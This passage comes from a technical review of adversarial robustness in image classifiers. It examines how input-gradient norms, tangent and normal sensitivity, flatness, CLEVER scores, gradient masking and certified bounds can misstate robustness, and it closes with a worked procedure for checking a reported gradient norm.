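| The slope is small at the data point but grows nearby | Slopes do grow near the data, but nobody has shown that the growth is specific to normal directions |
| An average hides a few steep slopes | It happens both across images and across random directions |
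| Equal norms conceal different normal shares | Networks with similar norms can have quite different shares |

### Normal sensitivity and the direction of the gradient

Srinivas and colleagues proved that a network is relatively insensitive to small normal noise exactly when its gradient lies close to the manifold. They add Gaussian noise u, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to an input x. They then compare the average squared change in an output f caused by the normal part of the noise, u_off, with the change caused by all of it. As σ shrinks to zero,

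$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} \;\to\; \frac{\|g-Pg\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

where g is the output's input gradient and Pg is its tangent part. For small noise, the change in f is close to g·u, and the average of its square is σ²‖g‖². The normal part of the noise acts only on the normal part of the gradient, which gives σ²‖g − Pg‖², and σ² cancels. For the gradient (3, 4) with all data on the horizontal axis, both sides equal 64%.

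The theorem concerns a ratio, which doesn't determine whether a network is robust. For example, the gradient (300, 400) has the same normal share as (3, 4) but is a hundred times larger. The theorem also holds only in the limit as the noise goes to zero.

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with adversarial training, or with Gaussian noise added to the images, each at a range of strengths. At every image, they used an autoencoder to estimate 128 tangent directions, which leaves 2,944 normal ones. They added random noise of a fixed size in either the tangent or the normal directions and measured how much the output changed.

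With little or no regularization, normal noise changed the output more than tangent noise. As the gradient penalty grew, sensitivity to normal noise fell steadily until it was lower than sensitivity to tangent noise, which stayed about the same. Tangent sensitivity fell only under stronger penalties, and accuracy dropped steeply along with it. The other training methods produced the same sequence.

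In their explanation, a penalty on the squared L2 norm is the sum of penalties on the tangent and normal parts, and only reducing the tangent part conflicts with fitting the labels. The earlier linear model with data at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) behaves the same way. Its input gradient is its weight vector, so weight decay is a gradient penalty. The table gives the weights after 500 training steps of size 0.1, starting from (0.5, 2).

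| Penalty strength λ | Tangent weight | Normal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The CIFAR-10 experiment used random noise rather than attacks, so equal tangent and normal sensitivity does not imply equal vulnerability to attack. To first order, noise of length r spread over j directions changes the output by about r/√j times the length of the gradient's part in those directions. If the tangent and normal noise had the same length, then when the two sensitivities were equal, the normal part of the gradient was still √(2,944/128) ≈ 4.8 times as long as the tangent part. An attacker, who can choose the worst direction, would therefore change the output about 4.8 times as much in the normal directions as in the tangent directions with a perturbation of the same length. Normal sensitivity did decline, but a network can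 be less sensitive to noise in the normal directions than in the tangent directions and still be easier to attack in the normal ones.

### Gradients measured only along the manifold

A gradient taken in the latent space of a generative model has no normal part at all. If a decoder turns a list of numbers z into an image, the chain rule gives the gradient of the score with respect to z as

$$\nabla_z f(\text{dec}(z)) = J^{\top} g$$

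where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The columns of J are tangent vectors, which are perpendicular to every normal direction, so the normal part of g contributes exactly zero.

If the margin is 1 and its gradient has a tangent part of 0.1 and a normal part of 1, the boundary is about 1 away. When the decoder moves the image by one unit for each unit of z, the latent gradient norm is 0.1, which would give an estimated distance of 10.

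For example, in EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every image. Stutz and colleagues point out that an image in which an attack has changed these pixels therefore has zero probability under the data distribution. A decoder that reproduces the data exactly never changes these pixels, so the latent gradient is the same however strongly the classifier's output depends on them.

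Latent norms also depend on the decoder's scale. If one unit of z moves the image by five units, the latent gradient in the example becomes 0.5, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Stutz and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 for both pixels and latent variables, but the units differ, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

Trained networks show this gap. Based on the earlier PCA measurements, a norm restricted to the leading 300 directions would overstate the distance to the boundary by a factor of about four for the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet. For the ordinary ImageNet networks, a norm restricted to the leading 400 directions would overstate it by a factor of seven to ten.

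This is consistent with attack results, since the CIFAR-10 network that Xiao and colleagues trained on generator attacks still had almost no robustness to pixel attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* traces fragility to low-variance features that training learns slowly. A measurement restricted to high-variance directions would leave out those features.

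Latent gradients are still useful for testing whether a network handles realistic variation, such as a slightly thicker pen stroke, but they are the wrong measure of robustness to an attacker who can change pixels freely.

### Slopes that grow a short step from the data

The full gradient can also miss a normal weakness, if the slope in the normal direction is zero at the data point and steep nearby. Let t be the position along the manifold and n the distance from it in a normal direction, and suppose the margin is

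$$m(t,n) = t - 100n^2$$

At the data point (1, 0), the margin is 1 and its gradient is (1, 0), which has norm 1. The predicted distance to the decision boundary is therefore 1, but moving n by 0.1 brings the margin to zero. The nearest boundary point is 0.0999 away, so the prediction is about ten times too large.

| Normal distance n, with t = 1 | Margin | Gradient norm | Normal share of squared length |
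|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 10.0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20.0 | 99.8% |

The normal slope is zero at every point on the manifold, so measuring the gradient at more data points would not reveal the weakness. A gradient penalty at those points would not remove it either, because the coefficient 100 does not affect the gradient there. The second-order bound does account for the weakness. With a curvature limit of 200, it gives a safe distance of 0.095, just below the true distance, but only because the limit covers the normal direction.

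The theorem about normal noise also holds here, but its limit is misleading. As σ shrinks, the normal share of the noise sensitivity goes to zero, which is the normal share of the gradient. But the normal share of the noise sensitivity is 3% at σ = 0.001 and already 75% at σ = 0.01.

A steep slope like this must appear somewhere between the data point and the adversarial example. Here, the margin falls by 1 over a distance of 0.1, so the gradient norm must be at least 10 at some point on the way. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use the mean value theorem to make a similar point about all the scores together.

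They also measured the growth in networks trained on MNIST. The table gives the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the original images and at adversarial versions made with DeepFool.

| Training | At the images | At adversarial examples | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 | 34% |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 | 1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 | 75% |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 | 81% |

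The ordinary and adversarially trained networks have nearly the same norm at the images and differ clearly only in the second column. The Jacobian penalty lowered the norm by a factor of 4.4 at the images but 3.4 at the adversarial examples, so measuring only at the images overstates its effect. The growth in the norm from the images to the adversarial examples is still mild compared with the constructed example. In the ImageNet networks described earlier, the slope similarly rose faster near the image after a gradient penalty than after adversarial training.

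Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, took measurements much farther from the data, using a network that classified every MNIST training image correctly. They measured its Jacobian along an ellipse in pixel space that passed through three training digits. Between the digits, the ellipse passed through blends of images that don't look like real digits. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each training image and rose between them. Along random ellipses, which almost never come near real data, it stayed roughly constant.

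Saturation may explain part of this pattern. Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the probabilities, which shrinks wherever the network is confident, and the network was presumably most confident near its training images. But they also counted how often the path crossed between linear regions of the network. These crossings do not depend on the softmax, and they were also rarer near the training images, so the network does behave differently near its data. However, the digits are much farther apart than a normal perturbation budget, so the experiment does not show steep slopes within an attacker's reach.

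Checking the gradient throughout the perturbation budget around each training image would fix part of the problem. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) proposes penalizing the largest L1 norm of the loss gradient anywhere in the L∞ budget. But this can still miss large gradients around new images. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that, during adversarial training, the largest nearby gradient grew much faster over the data distribution as a whole than around the training images.

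None of these studies separated normal from tangent directions. Attack paths on images run mostly normal to the estimated manifold, so growth along them does occur off the manifold. But a normal slope that is zero at the data and steep within the perturbation budget, as in t − 100n², has been demonstrated only in constructed examples.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied a different kind of flatness with the same weakness. They measure how little the loss changes when the weights of the last layer change. Let φ be the list of features that the network computes just before that layer, w the layer's weights and p_j the predicted probabilities. Their measure, relative sharpness, is

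$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\;\sum_i \varphi_i^2$$

and a low value means a flat loss. This relates to input perturbations because the last layer is linear, so a small change in its features has the same effect as some small change in its weights. If the features change by at most L per unit of input, and φ has length at least r, an input perturbation of length δ raises the loss by at most

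$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3L^6}{24r^3}\,Kq$$

for K classes and q features, with inputs scaled to a length of at most 1.

The second term does not contain κ, so even a perfectly flat network gets only a limited guarantee. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and L = 10, the formula guarantees that the loss rises by less than 0.69 only for perturbations shorter than 0.0015. The paper therefore concludes that flatness gives local but not global robustness. The bound also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, so it omits the first-order term. At a minimum, the gradients average to zero over the training set, but the gradient for a single image may not be zero. The earlier counterexample with three data points relies on this difference.

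Walter and colleagues then made networks flatter without retraining them by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising s from 1 to 100 increased accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 93%. Yet every adversarial example built at s = 1 still worked at the larger scales. The networks were no more robust, and PGD had failed because the loss was saturated.

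Their plots of the loss along attack paths show the same thing. At large s, the loss stays almost constant for some distance and then shoots up. A two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−sm)), reproduces this:

| Margin before scaling | Loss at s = 1 | Loss at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | 0.74 | 5.0 |

The flat region ends near the decision boundary, which adversarial training moves but scaling the weights does not. Walter and colleagues report that adversarial training made the flat region about 20 times wider, even though sharpness at clean images was higher (1.0, compared with 0.6 for ordinary training). Ranking the two networks by flatness at the data would therefore wrongly rate the ordinarily trained one as more robust.

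Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) found in *The Uncanny Valley* that the loss becomes flat again, by their measure, beyond the decision boundary. They tracked ten-step PGD attacks on four network designs. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until around the third step, where the label flipped, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. Adversarial training moved this second flat region farther away. In networks trained with budgets of 6/255 or more, an attack with a budget of 12/255 stayed in sharp regions, but an attack with a budget of 24/255 and 50 steps reached the flat region.

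The factor Σp_j(1 − p_j) explains the pattern, because it is largest when the network is undecided and nearly zero when it is confident, whether or not it is right. The input gradient of the loss behaves differently, and which label the loss uses makes all the difference. With two classes, the factors that multiply the margin gradient are:

| Probability of the correct class | Σp_j(1 − p_j) | Factor in loss gradient, correct label | Factor in loss gradient, predicted label |
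|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The loss gradient for the correct label can be large at a confidently misclassified input, but the correct label isn't known when the network is in use. If the operator computes the gradient for the predicted label instead, an adversarial example deep inside the wrong class has a small gradient norm and looks as safe as a clean image.

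The abstract of the 2026 paper also claims that, to stay robust beyond a local neighbourhood, "the loss needs to curve sharply away from the data manifold". The paper does not estimate a manifold or separate normal from tangent directions, and none of its propositions contains this claim. The quoted sentence is therefore not a finding about normal directions, nor is it advice that sharp curvature protects a network. The closest evidence is that the flat region ends abruptly along attack paths. These results fit the reading that a network with a very flat loss around each image must change its loss abruptly somewhere farther out, because it still has to tell classes apart. A measurement at the data point will not show where this happens. That supports the concern about slopes that appear nearby, but it gives no reason to think they are steeper off the manifold than along it.

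### Averages that hide steep slopes

Reported gradient norms are usually averages over many images, and very different networks can have the same average. Suppose two networks are nearly linear and have a margin of 1 at every image. In the first, 90% of images have a gradient norm of 0.1 and 10% have a norm of 20, for a mean of 2.09. In the second, every image has a norm of 2.09. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 breaks 10% of images in the first network and none in the second. Raising the budget to 0.5 still breaks only 10% in the first network, but breaks all of them in the second. You can't tell from the mean which network is more robust, because that depends on the budget.

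Real gradient norms also vary widely from image to image, as the adversarially trained Swin-B showed. Novak and colleagues plotted individual test images and found that those with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified. Some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, so a small norm doesn't guarantee that an image is classified correctly.

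Averaging causes a subtler problem when a measure moves all the data by a shared rule. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) relates flatness to the mean change in loss when every data point x moves in the direction Ax, for a single matrix A of norm at most 1. As the paper notes, this mean can hide large changes at individual points, and the rule cannot describe independent perturbations. For example, given two nearly identical points, (1, 0, …) and (1, ε, 0, …), an attacker could push the first along the first axis and the second along the second axis. No allowed matrix can do both when ε is small, because a matrix of norm at most 1 moves nearly identical points in nearly the same direction.

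Averaging over directions can hide a weakness even at a single image. For one output, the gradient norm gives the worst-case slope, and dividing it by √d gives the typical slope in a random direction. But if sensitivity is estimated by trying random perturbations, the raw change in the output understates the worst case by a factor of about 55 on a CIFAR-10 image.

Curvature can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the input space has 3,070 more normal directions, none of which affects the margin t − 100n². An attacker still needs a step of only 0.1. A random perturbation of that length lowers the margin by only 0.0003 on average, because so little of it lies along n. It would need a length of about 5.5 to lower the margin by 1 on average. A network can therefore have a small gradient at the data and withstand random noise of the same length as the attack, but still be easy to fool in one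 normal direction. Ordinary networks are known to withstand noise at sizes where attacks succeed, but the combination of a flat data point and a single curved normal direction is again a constructed case.

### Equal norms with different normal shares

In the earlier example, the normal share of the gradient (3, 4) was 64% or 2%, depending on where the data lay. In both cases, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change the score by 5ε to first order, so the normal share adds nothing to the norm as a measure of robustness.

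Researchers often display the input gradient as an image to show which pixels a network relies on. If the gradient is mostly normal to the data manifold, the picture mainly shows how the network would react to changes that never occur in real images, and it tends to look like noise.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier would have no such component. A Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true distribution p(x | y) of the images in each class, has the gradient

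$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

when the classes are equally common. They take the gradient of each class distribution to be tangent to the manifold, which makes the whole expression tangent. Anything that is independent of the class, such as a background, contributes the same vector d to every term. The probabilities sum to one, so d cancels. The gradient is left with only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes, which the paper calls the signal.

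They tested whether trained networks approach this ideal by comparing their gradients with those of a diffusion model, a generative model that estimates how the probability of an image changes with its pixels. On CIFAR-10, the gradients looked most similar at an intermediate strength of regularization. At that strength, the networks were still accurate and had become less sensitive to normal noise than to tangent noise. In another test, each image contained a handwritten digit and an irrelevant letter A. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the difference considerably. Visual similarity is only an indirect sign that a gradient is tangent, but both results suggest that training for robustness can bring gradients closer to tangent.

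The normal share also indicates how far training could reduce the norm without changing scores on the data. Any further reduction has to weaken the slope that separates the classes. For a linear score with gradient (3, 4) and data on the horizontal axis, removing the normal part cuts the norm from 5 to 3 and increases the L2 distance to the boundary by two-thirds. With data on the 45-degree line, removing the normal part cuts the norm only to 4.95 and increases the distance by 1%.

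Trained networks with similar gradient norms can also differ in the share of the gradient that lies in the leading PCA directions. When Li and colleagues added noise to the training of their 800-direction DenseNet, this share nearly doubled, and the network became harder to fool even though its gradient norm rose slightly. This is consistent with the first-order account, because the distance to the boundary also depends on the margin, which the loss gradient norm does not measure separately.

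## What should be measured alongside the gradient norm?

A second measurement can reveal most of the failures described so far, but each available measurement also misses something.

| Measurement | Rough cost per image | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient norm nearby | Thousands of gradients or more | Slopes that grow away from the data point | Steep slopes in a few directions; masked gradients |
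| Gradient consistency | About five gradients | A gradient that changes direction | A gradient that only grows longer |
| Tangent and normal parts | One gradient, plus a model of the data | Where the sensitivity lies | How far away the decision boundary is |
| Strong attacks | Up to thousands of passes through the network | Actual adversarial examples | Examples the attacks fail to find |
| Certified bound | From a few passes to hours | A region with no adversarial examples | Safety beyond the region it can prove |

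### Estimating the largest norm nearby

Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee needs the largest gradient norm within a radius R of the image, which they could bound only for networks with one hidden layer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating it by sampling, which works for networks of any size. Their score, called CLEVER, takes five steps for each wrong class:

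1. Draw 1,024 random points within the radius, and compute the gradient of the score gap at each one.
2. Record the largest dual norm among them.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and use its upper end point as the estimate of the largest norm.
5. Divide the score gap at the image by this estimate. If the result is larger than R, use R instead.

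The fit is needed because the largest sampled norm is almost always below the true maximum. According to extreme value theory, if the maxima of large batches settle into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, which the gradient norms of a network with bounded slopes should also have.

CLEVER is meant to estimate a distance within which no adversarial example exists, so it should be smaller than the distance to any adversarial example an attack finds. Weng and colleagues compared it with the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on 100 ImageNet images, using a random wrong class as the target.

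| Network | Mean CLEVER score | Mean attack distance | Images where CLEVER exceeded the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |

CLEVER scores were certainly too high for the images in the last column, because the attack found adversarial examples at smaller distances than the scores, though Weng and colleagues say the excess was fairly small. CLEVER also ranks the three networks in the opposite order from the attack. The attack distances are not exact either, but the disagreement is a reason not to use CLEVER scores to choose between similar networks.

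Sampling can miss the largest gradient norm, as the earlier margin t − 100n² shows. Suppose the input again has 3,070 further directions that don't affect the margin. From the data point with t = 1 and n = 0, the boundary is 0.1 away. A random point at a distance of 0.3 has typically moved only about 0.005 along n. The largest of 512,000 sampled norms would be about 5.4, while the true maximum within that radius is 60. Dividing the margin of 1 by 5.4 gives a safe distance of 0.19, almost twice the true distance. The Weibull fit would raise the estimated norm, but it would have to nearly double the estimate to keep the score from exceeding the true distance.

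With R = 5, the radius Weng and colleagues used, the same calculation gives 0.011, about a ninth of the real distance. The score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the radius.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that CLEVER fails in the same circumstances as gradient-based attacks. Rounding every pixel to one of 255 levels before it enters a fragile network barely changes the predictions, so the network stays fragile. But every sampled gradient becomes zero, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

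CLEVER is intended only for functions with bounded slopes, but a rounded value jumps from one level to the next, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep, narrow ramps. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost never land on one. This version is rather artificial for images because, with 3,072 coordinates and 512,000 samples, the ramps would have to take up less than a billionth of each step for the samples to be likely to miss them all.

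The more practical concern is that rounding in computer arithmetic can make the gradient of a saturated unit in a network exactly zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation by using the scores before the softmax, and that sampling many points helps it escape small regions of masked gradients. For rounding and similar operations, they used backward pass differentiable approximation, which applies the operation as usual but calculates the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged.

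They tested this on a DenseNet trained on ImageNet, again with random target classes. The mean score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 when each colour value was cut from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Neither operation made the network look more robust, so the correction worked.

The reply deals well with masking that the evaluator knows about. It doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed, or with a saturated unit in a hidden layer, because using the final scores doesn't bypass that unit. The estimate is also still not a guarantee.

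### Penalizing the largest norm

Local flatness regularization uses the same maximum in training. If γ is the largest L1 norm of the loss gradient within an L∞ budget of ε, then *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* proves that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\le\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\gamma$$

The proof adds up the slopes along a straight path, as Hein and Andriushchenko's does. With ε = 0, the method reduces to an ordinary gradient penalty at the data point. For larger ε, each training step first searches for the steepest point with a method like PGD, then adjusts the weights to reduce the gradient norm there.

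On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, a network trained this way classified 96.8% of images correctly under 40-step PGD, compared with 95.4% for adversarial training. The paper tested no other dataset and ran only gradient-based attacks. The penalty applies to the loss gradient, which saturation could also reduce.

The search for the steepest point can also fail. The score gradients of a ReLU network are constant within each linear region, so they don't indicate whether a neighbouring region is steeper. The bound holds only for the true maximum, but training penalizes whichever point the search finds.

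### Checking whether the gradient turns or grows

Gradient consistency takes much less computation to measure. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, compute the loss gradient at an image and at several random neighbours, made by changing every colour value by up to 1/255. They average the cosine between the original gradient and each of the others. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction. They use this average to decide when randomly resizing images helps a transfer attack, but it is also a quick check on whether the gradient at the data point is representative of the gradients around it.

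| Network on ImageNet | Training | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Standard | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Standard | 0.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, two versions | Adversarial | 0.98 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 1.00 |

A low value is a good reason to distrust the estimated distance to the boundary, m/g, but a high value is a weaker reason to trust it. The ordinary ViT-B/16 has a value closer to those of the robust networks than to Swin-B's, and repeated measurements vary by about 0.02. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and Chen found that two of four ordinary networks fell on the robust side of their cut-off.

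For the margin t − 100n², the average cosine is 0.92 with noise of the same size. This is a slight sign of the problem, which the norm at the data point misses entirely. But the cosine doesn't measure length. If the gradient grows from (3, 4) to (30, 40), the cosine is 1 even though the slope is ten times steeper, so the ratio of the two norms should also be reported.

Random neighbours also give little information about the direction an attacker would choose. PGD already computes the loss gradient at every step of its path, so recording how those gradients change takes almost no extra computation. This measurement distinguished the two robust Swin-B networks, whose gradient norms at the images were equal.

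Curvature can also be used directly in a distance estimate. Weng and colleagues' second version of CLEVER applies the formula for r_safe given earlier, but estimates the largest curvature by sampling. For a small CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, its mean score was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original version and 0.264 for the attack. When the target was the class with the second-highest score, the second version gave the larger estimate for 82% of images. Neither version is consistently better, and both give only estimates.

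### Reporting tangent and normal sensitivity

Researchers should report the tangent and normal parts of the full gradient separately, so that they don't measure only along the data manifold. They should also state how they estimated the tangent directions, how many there are, and what share of a random vector those directions would contain. They should try more than one cut-off for choosing the directions, because the cut-off can change whether the gradient's tangent share is above or below that of a random vector, as it did for Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

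Some ways of choosing directions take less computation than training an autoencoder. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, treats the changes made by mild, natural-looking image transformations as mostly tangent to the data manifold, and those made by pixelation or strong blur as having a large normal component. This needs no model of the data, but it assumes that the classification is correct, which a measurement ought to test.

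Another option is to find the directions to which the network responds most. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found seven such directions in a 784-dimensional space. Removing them from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two-thirds of the effect, while removing seven random directions made almost no difference. These directions show where the network is weak without requiring an estimate of the data manifold, but they don't show whether the weakness is on or off the manifold.

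A large normal share is not always a defect. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2020) uses a dataset with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The most robust classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, 0.15 from every point. Its gradient points straight away from the centre or towards it, so it is entirely normal to the data.

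They instead compare the gradient with the line from an image to the nearest example of the closest other class. If the network is linear between two such points, a distance D apart, and α is the cosine between the line and the gradient, then

$$\text{distance}_1 + \text{distance}_2 = \alpha D$$

where the left side adds the two points' distances to the boundary. For the spheres, D is 0.3. Perfect alignment gives a total of 0.3, or 0.15 each. If α falls to 0.5, the total halves.

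Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had better alignment on average, although the most robust network didn't always have the best alignment. For real images, they had to use a generative network to estimate the nearest example of the other class, so this measure also depends on a model of the data.

### Training that treats directions differently

Some training methods penalize sensitivity in chosen directions instead of shrinking the whole gradient. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) does this for point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object by the coordinates of points on its surface. Its method uses 2,048 points per object. It rotates the object slightly, adds small random noise to the points and compares the network's predictions before and after. The penalty is the difference between the predictions divided by the change in measured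 surface properties such as curvature, so it is largest when the shape barely changes but the prediction does. The network also receives the surface properties as extra inputs.

Accuracy under attack rose by an average of 20.0 percentage points on a set of computer-designed objects and 8.8 points on scanned real objects, across five network designs and eight attacks. Training took 2 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, but about half as long as adversarial training.

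The "manifold" in this method is the surface of a single object, so the results don't show that reducing sensitivity normal to the data manifold makes networks robust. One design, PointNet++, also shows a possible sign of gradient masking, because its accuracy was 61.8% under direct L∞ PGD but only 47.5% under a transfer attack. This evidence is ambiguous, since the transfer attack was also stronger than direct PGD against some undefended networks and may have had a different budget. Alonso and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

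*DeepDefense* (2025) also splits the gradient in two, but into parts parallel and perpendicular to the input vector, and trains the network to suppress the perpendicular part. For a CIFAR-10 image, this penalizes 3,071 of the 3,072 directions, including nearly all the tangent directions as well as the normal ones, so it is not "off-manifold" regularization.

### Attacks and certificates

Let r be the true distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example. An attack that succeeds at a distance of 0.03 proves that r is at most 0.03, and a certificate for 0.01 proves that r is at least 0.01. An attack that fails at 0.03 doesn't prove that r is greater than 0.03, because it may have missed an adversarial example within that distance.

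The largest sampled gradient norm can't exceed the true maximum, so dividing the margin by it tends to overstate the safe distance. An incomplete attack also overstates it when it misses the closest adversarial example. Masked gradients can cause both errors at once, so a high CLEVER score, which is computed from sampled gradients, and a failed PGD attack are not independent evidence of robustness.

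A robustness certificate requires a proven upper bound on the gradient norm throughout the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews ways to compute one. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network, and practical methods compute a looser bound instead.

The simplest method takes the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplies these factors together. This is fast but can greatly overestimate the true value, because it assumes that every layer's steepest direction lines up with the next layer's. Luo and colleagues cite a calculation for random, unaligned layers in which the true value is smaller by a factor of about π for each layer after the first, or nearly 30,000 for ten layers. Layers in trained networks are not independent, so the size of the overestimate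 will differ.

Fast-Lip, another method in the review, is tighter because it covers only inputs within the budget. It determines which ReLUs must stay on, which must stay off and which could be either. Suppose three hidden neurons contribute 3, 2 and −1 to one entry of the gradient when they are on. If the first must stay on and the other two could be either, the entry must lie between 2 and 5. Fast-Lip takes the largest possible size of each entry, here 5, and computes the norm from those values. This gives a valid upper limit, but it may be too high because the entries may not all reach their largest sizes at the same input.

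LipMIP computes the exact maximum gradient norm for ReLU networks in certain norms by solving an integer program, but this is impractical for large networks. One can also design a network whose gradient norm has a known upper bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes networks with orthonormal weights whose scores can never change by more than the input does in L2 norm. The gap between two scores then has a gradient norm of at most √2, so a margin of 1 certifies the prediction within an L2 distance of about 0.71. This takes no sampling or search, but the constraint limits what the network can learn.

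### A procedure for checking a reported gradient norm

Someone who has been given a gradient norm as evidence of robustness can check it in five steps:

1. Ask for the gradient of the margin over all pixels, measured on correctly classified test images. Use the dual norm for the attacker's budget, such as L1 for L∞.
2. Divide each image's margin by its gradient norm, checking every wrong class. Report how many results exceed the budget instead of averaging the norms.
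3. Measure the norm again at random points within the budget and along the path of a PGD attack that lowers the margin.
4. Run AutoAttack at the stated budget, then try adversarial examples built on another network. If the model rounds or otherwise preprocesses its input, use an approximate gradient for that operation.
5. If the application needs a guarantee, compute a certified bound.

The tangent and normal parts can help explain a weakness, but they can't replace any of these steps.

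Suppose a developer reports a loss gradient norm of 0.01 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and says the classifier is robust to L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The table is for one test image, where the margin is 6 and only one wrong class has a substantial probability.

| Measurement | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the loss gradient | 0.01 | Very little, since the correct class has probability 0.9975 and the loss is saturated |
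| L1 norm of the margin gradient | 150 | Estimated distance 6/150, or 10.2/255, outside the budget |
| Largest L1 norm at random points | 165 | Estimated distance 9.3/255, still outside |
| L1 norm along the PGD path | Rises steadily from 150 to 300 | The boundary may lie inside the budget |
| AutoAttack | Adversarial example at 7.3/255 | The true distance is at most 7.3/255 |
| Certified limit on the L1 norm | 1,500 | The true distance is at least 6/1,500, or 1.0/255 |

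In the fourth row, the average slope along the path is about 225. Over the full budget, an attacker who follows the steepest direction could therefore lower the margin by 225 × 8/255 ≈ 7, which is more than the available 6. The measurements at random points did not reveal this risk.

Suppose the evaluator repeats this for 1,000 test images. The model classifies 940 correctly, and the estimated distance exceeds the budget for 610 of them. AutoAttack leaves 420 correct, and the transferred examples break another 15, leaving 405. The certificate covers 30 images at the full budget. The model's robust accuracy is therefore between 3% and 40.5%, and the evaluator should check the 15 images that only the transferred examples broke for gradient masking.
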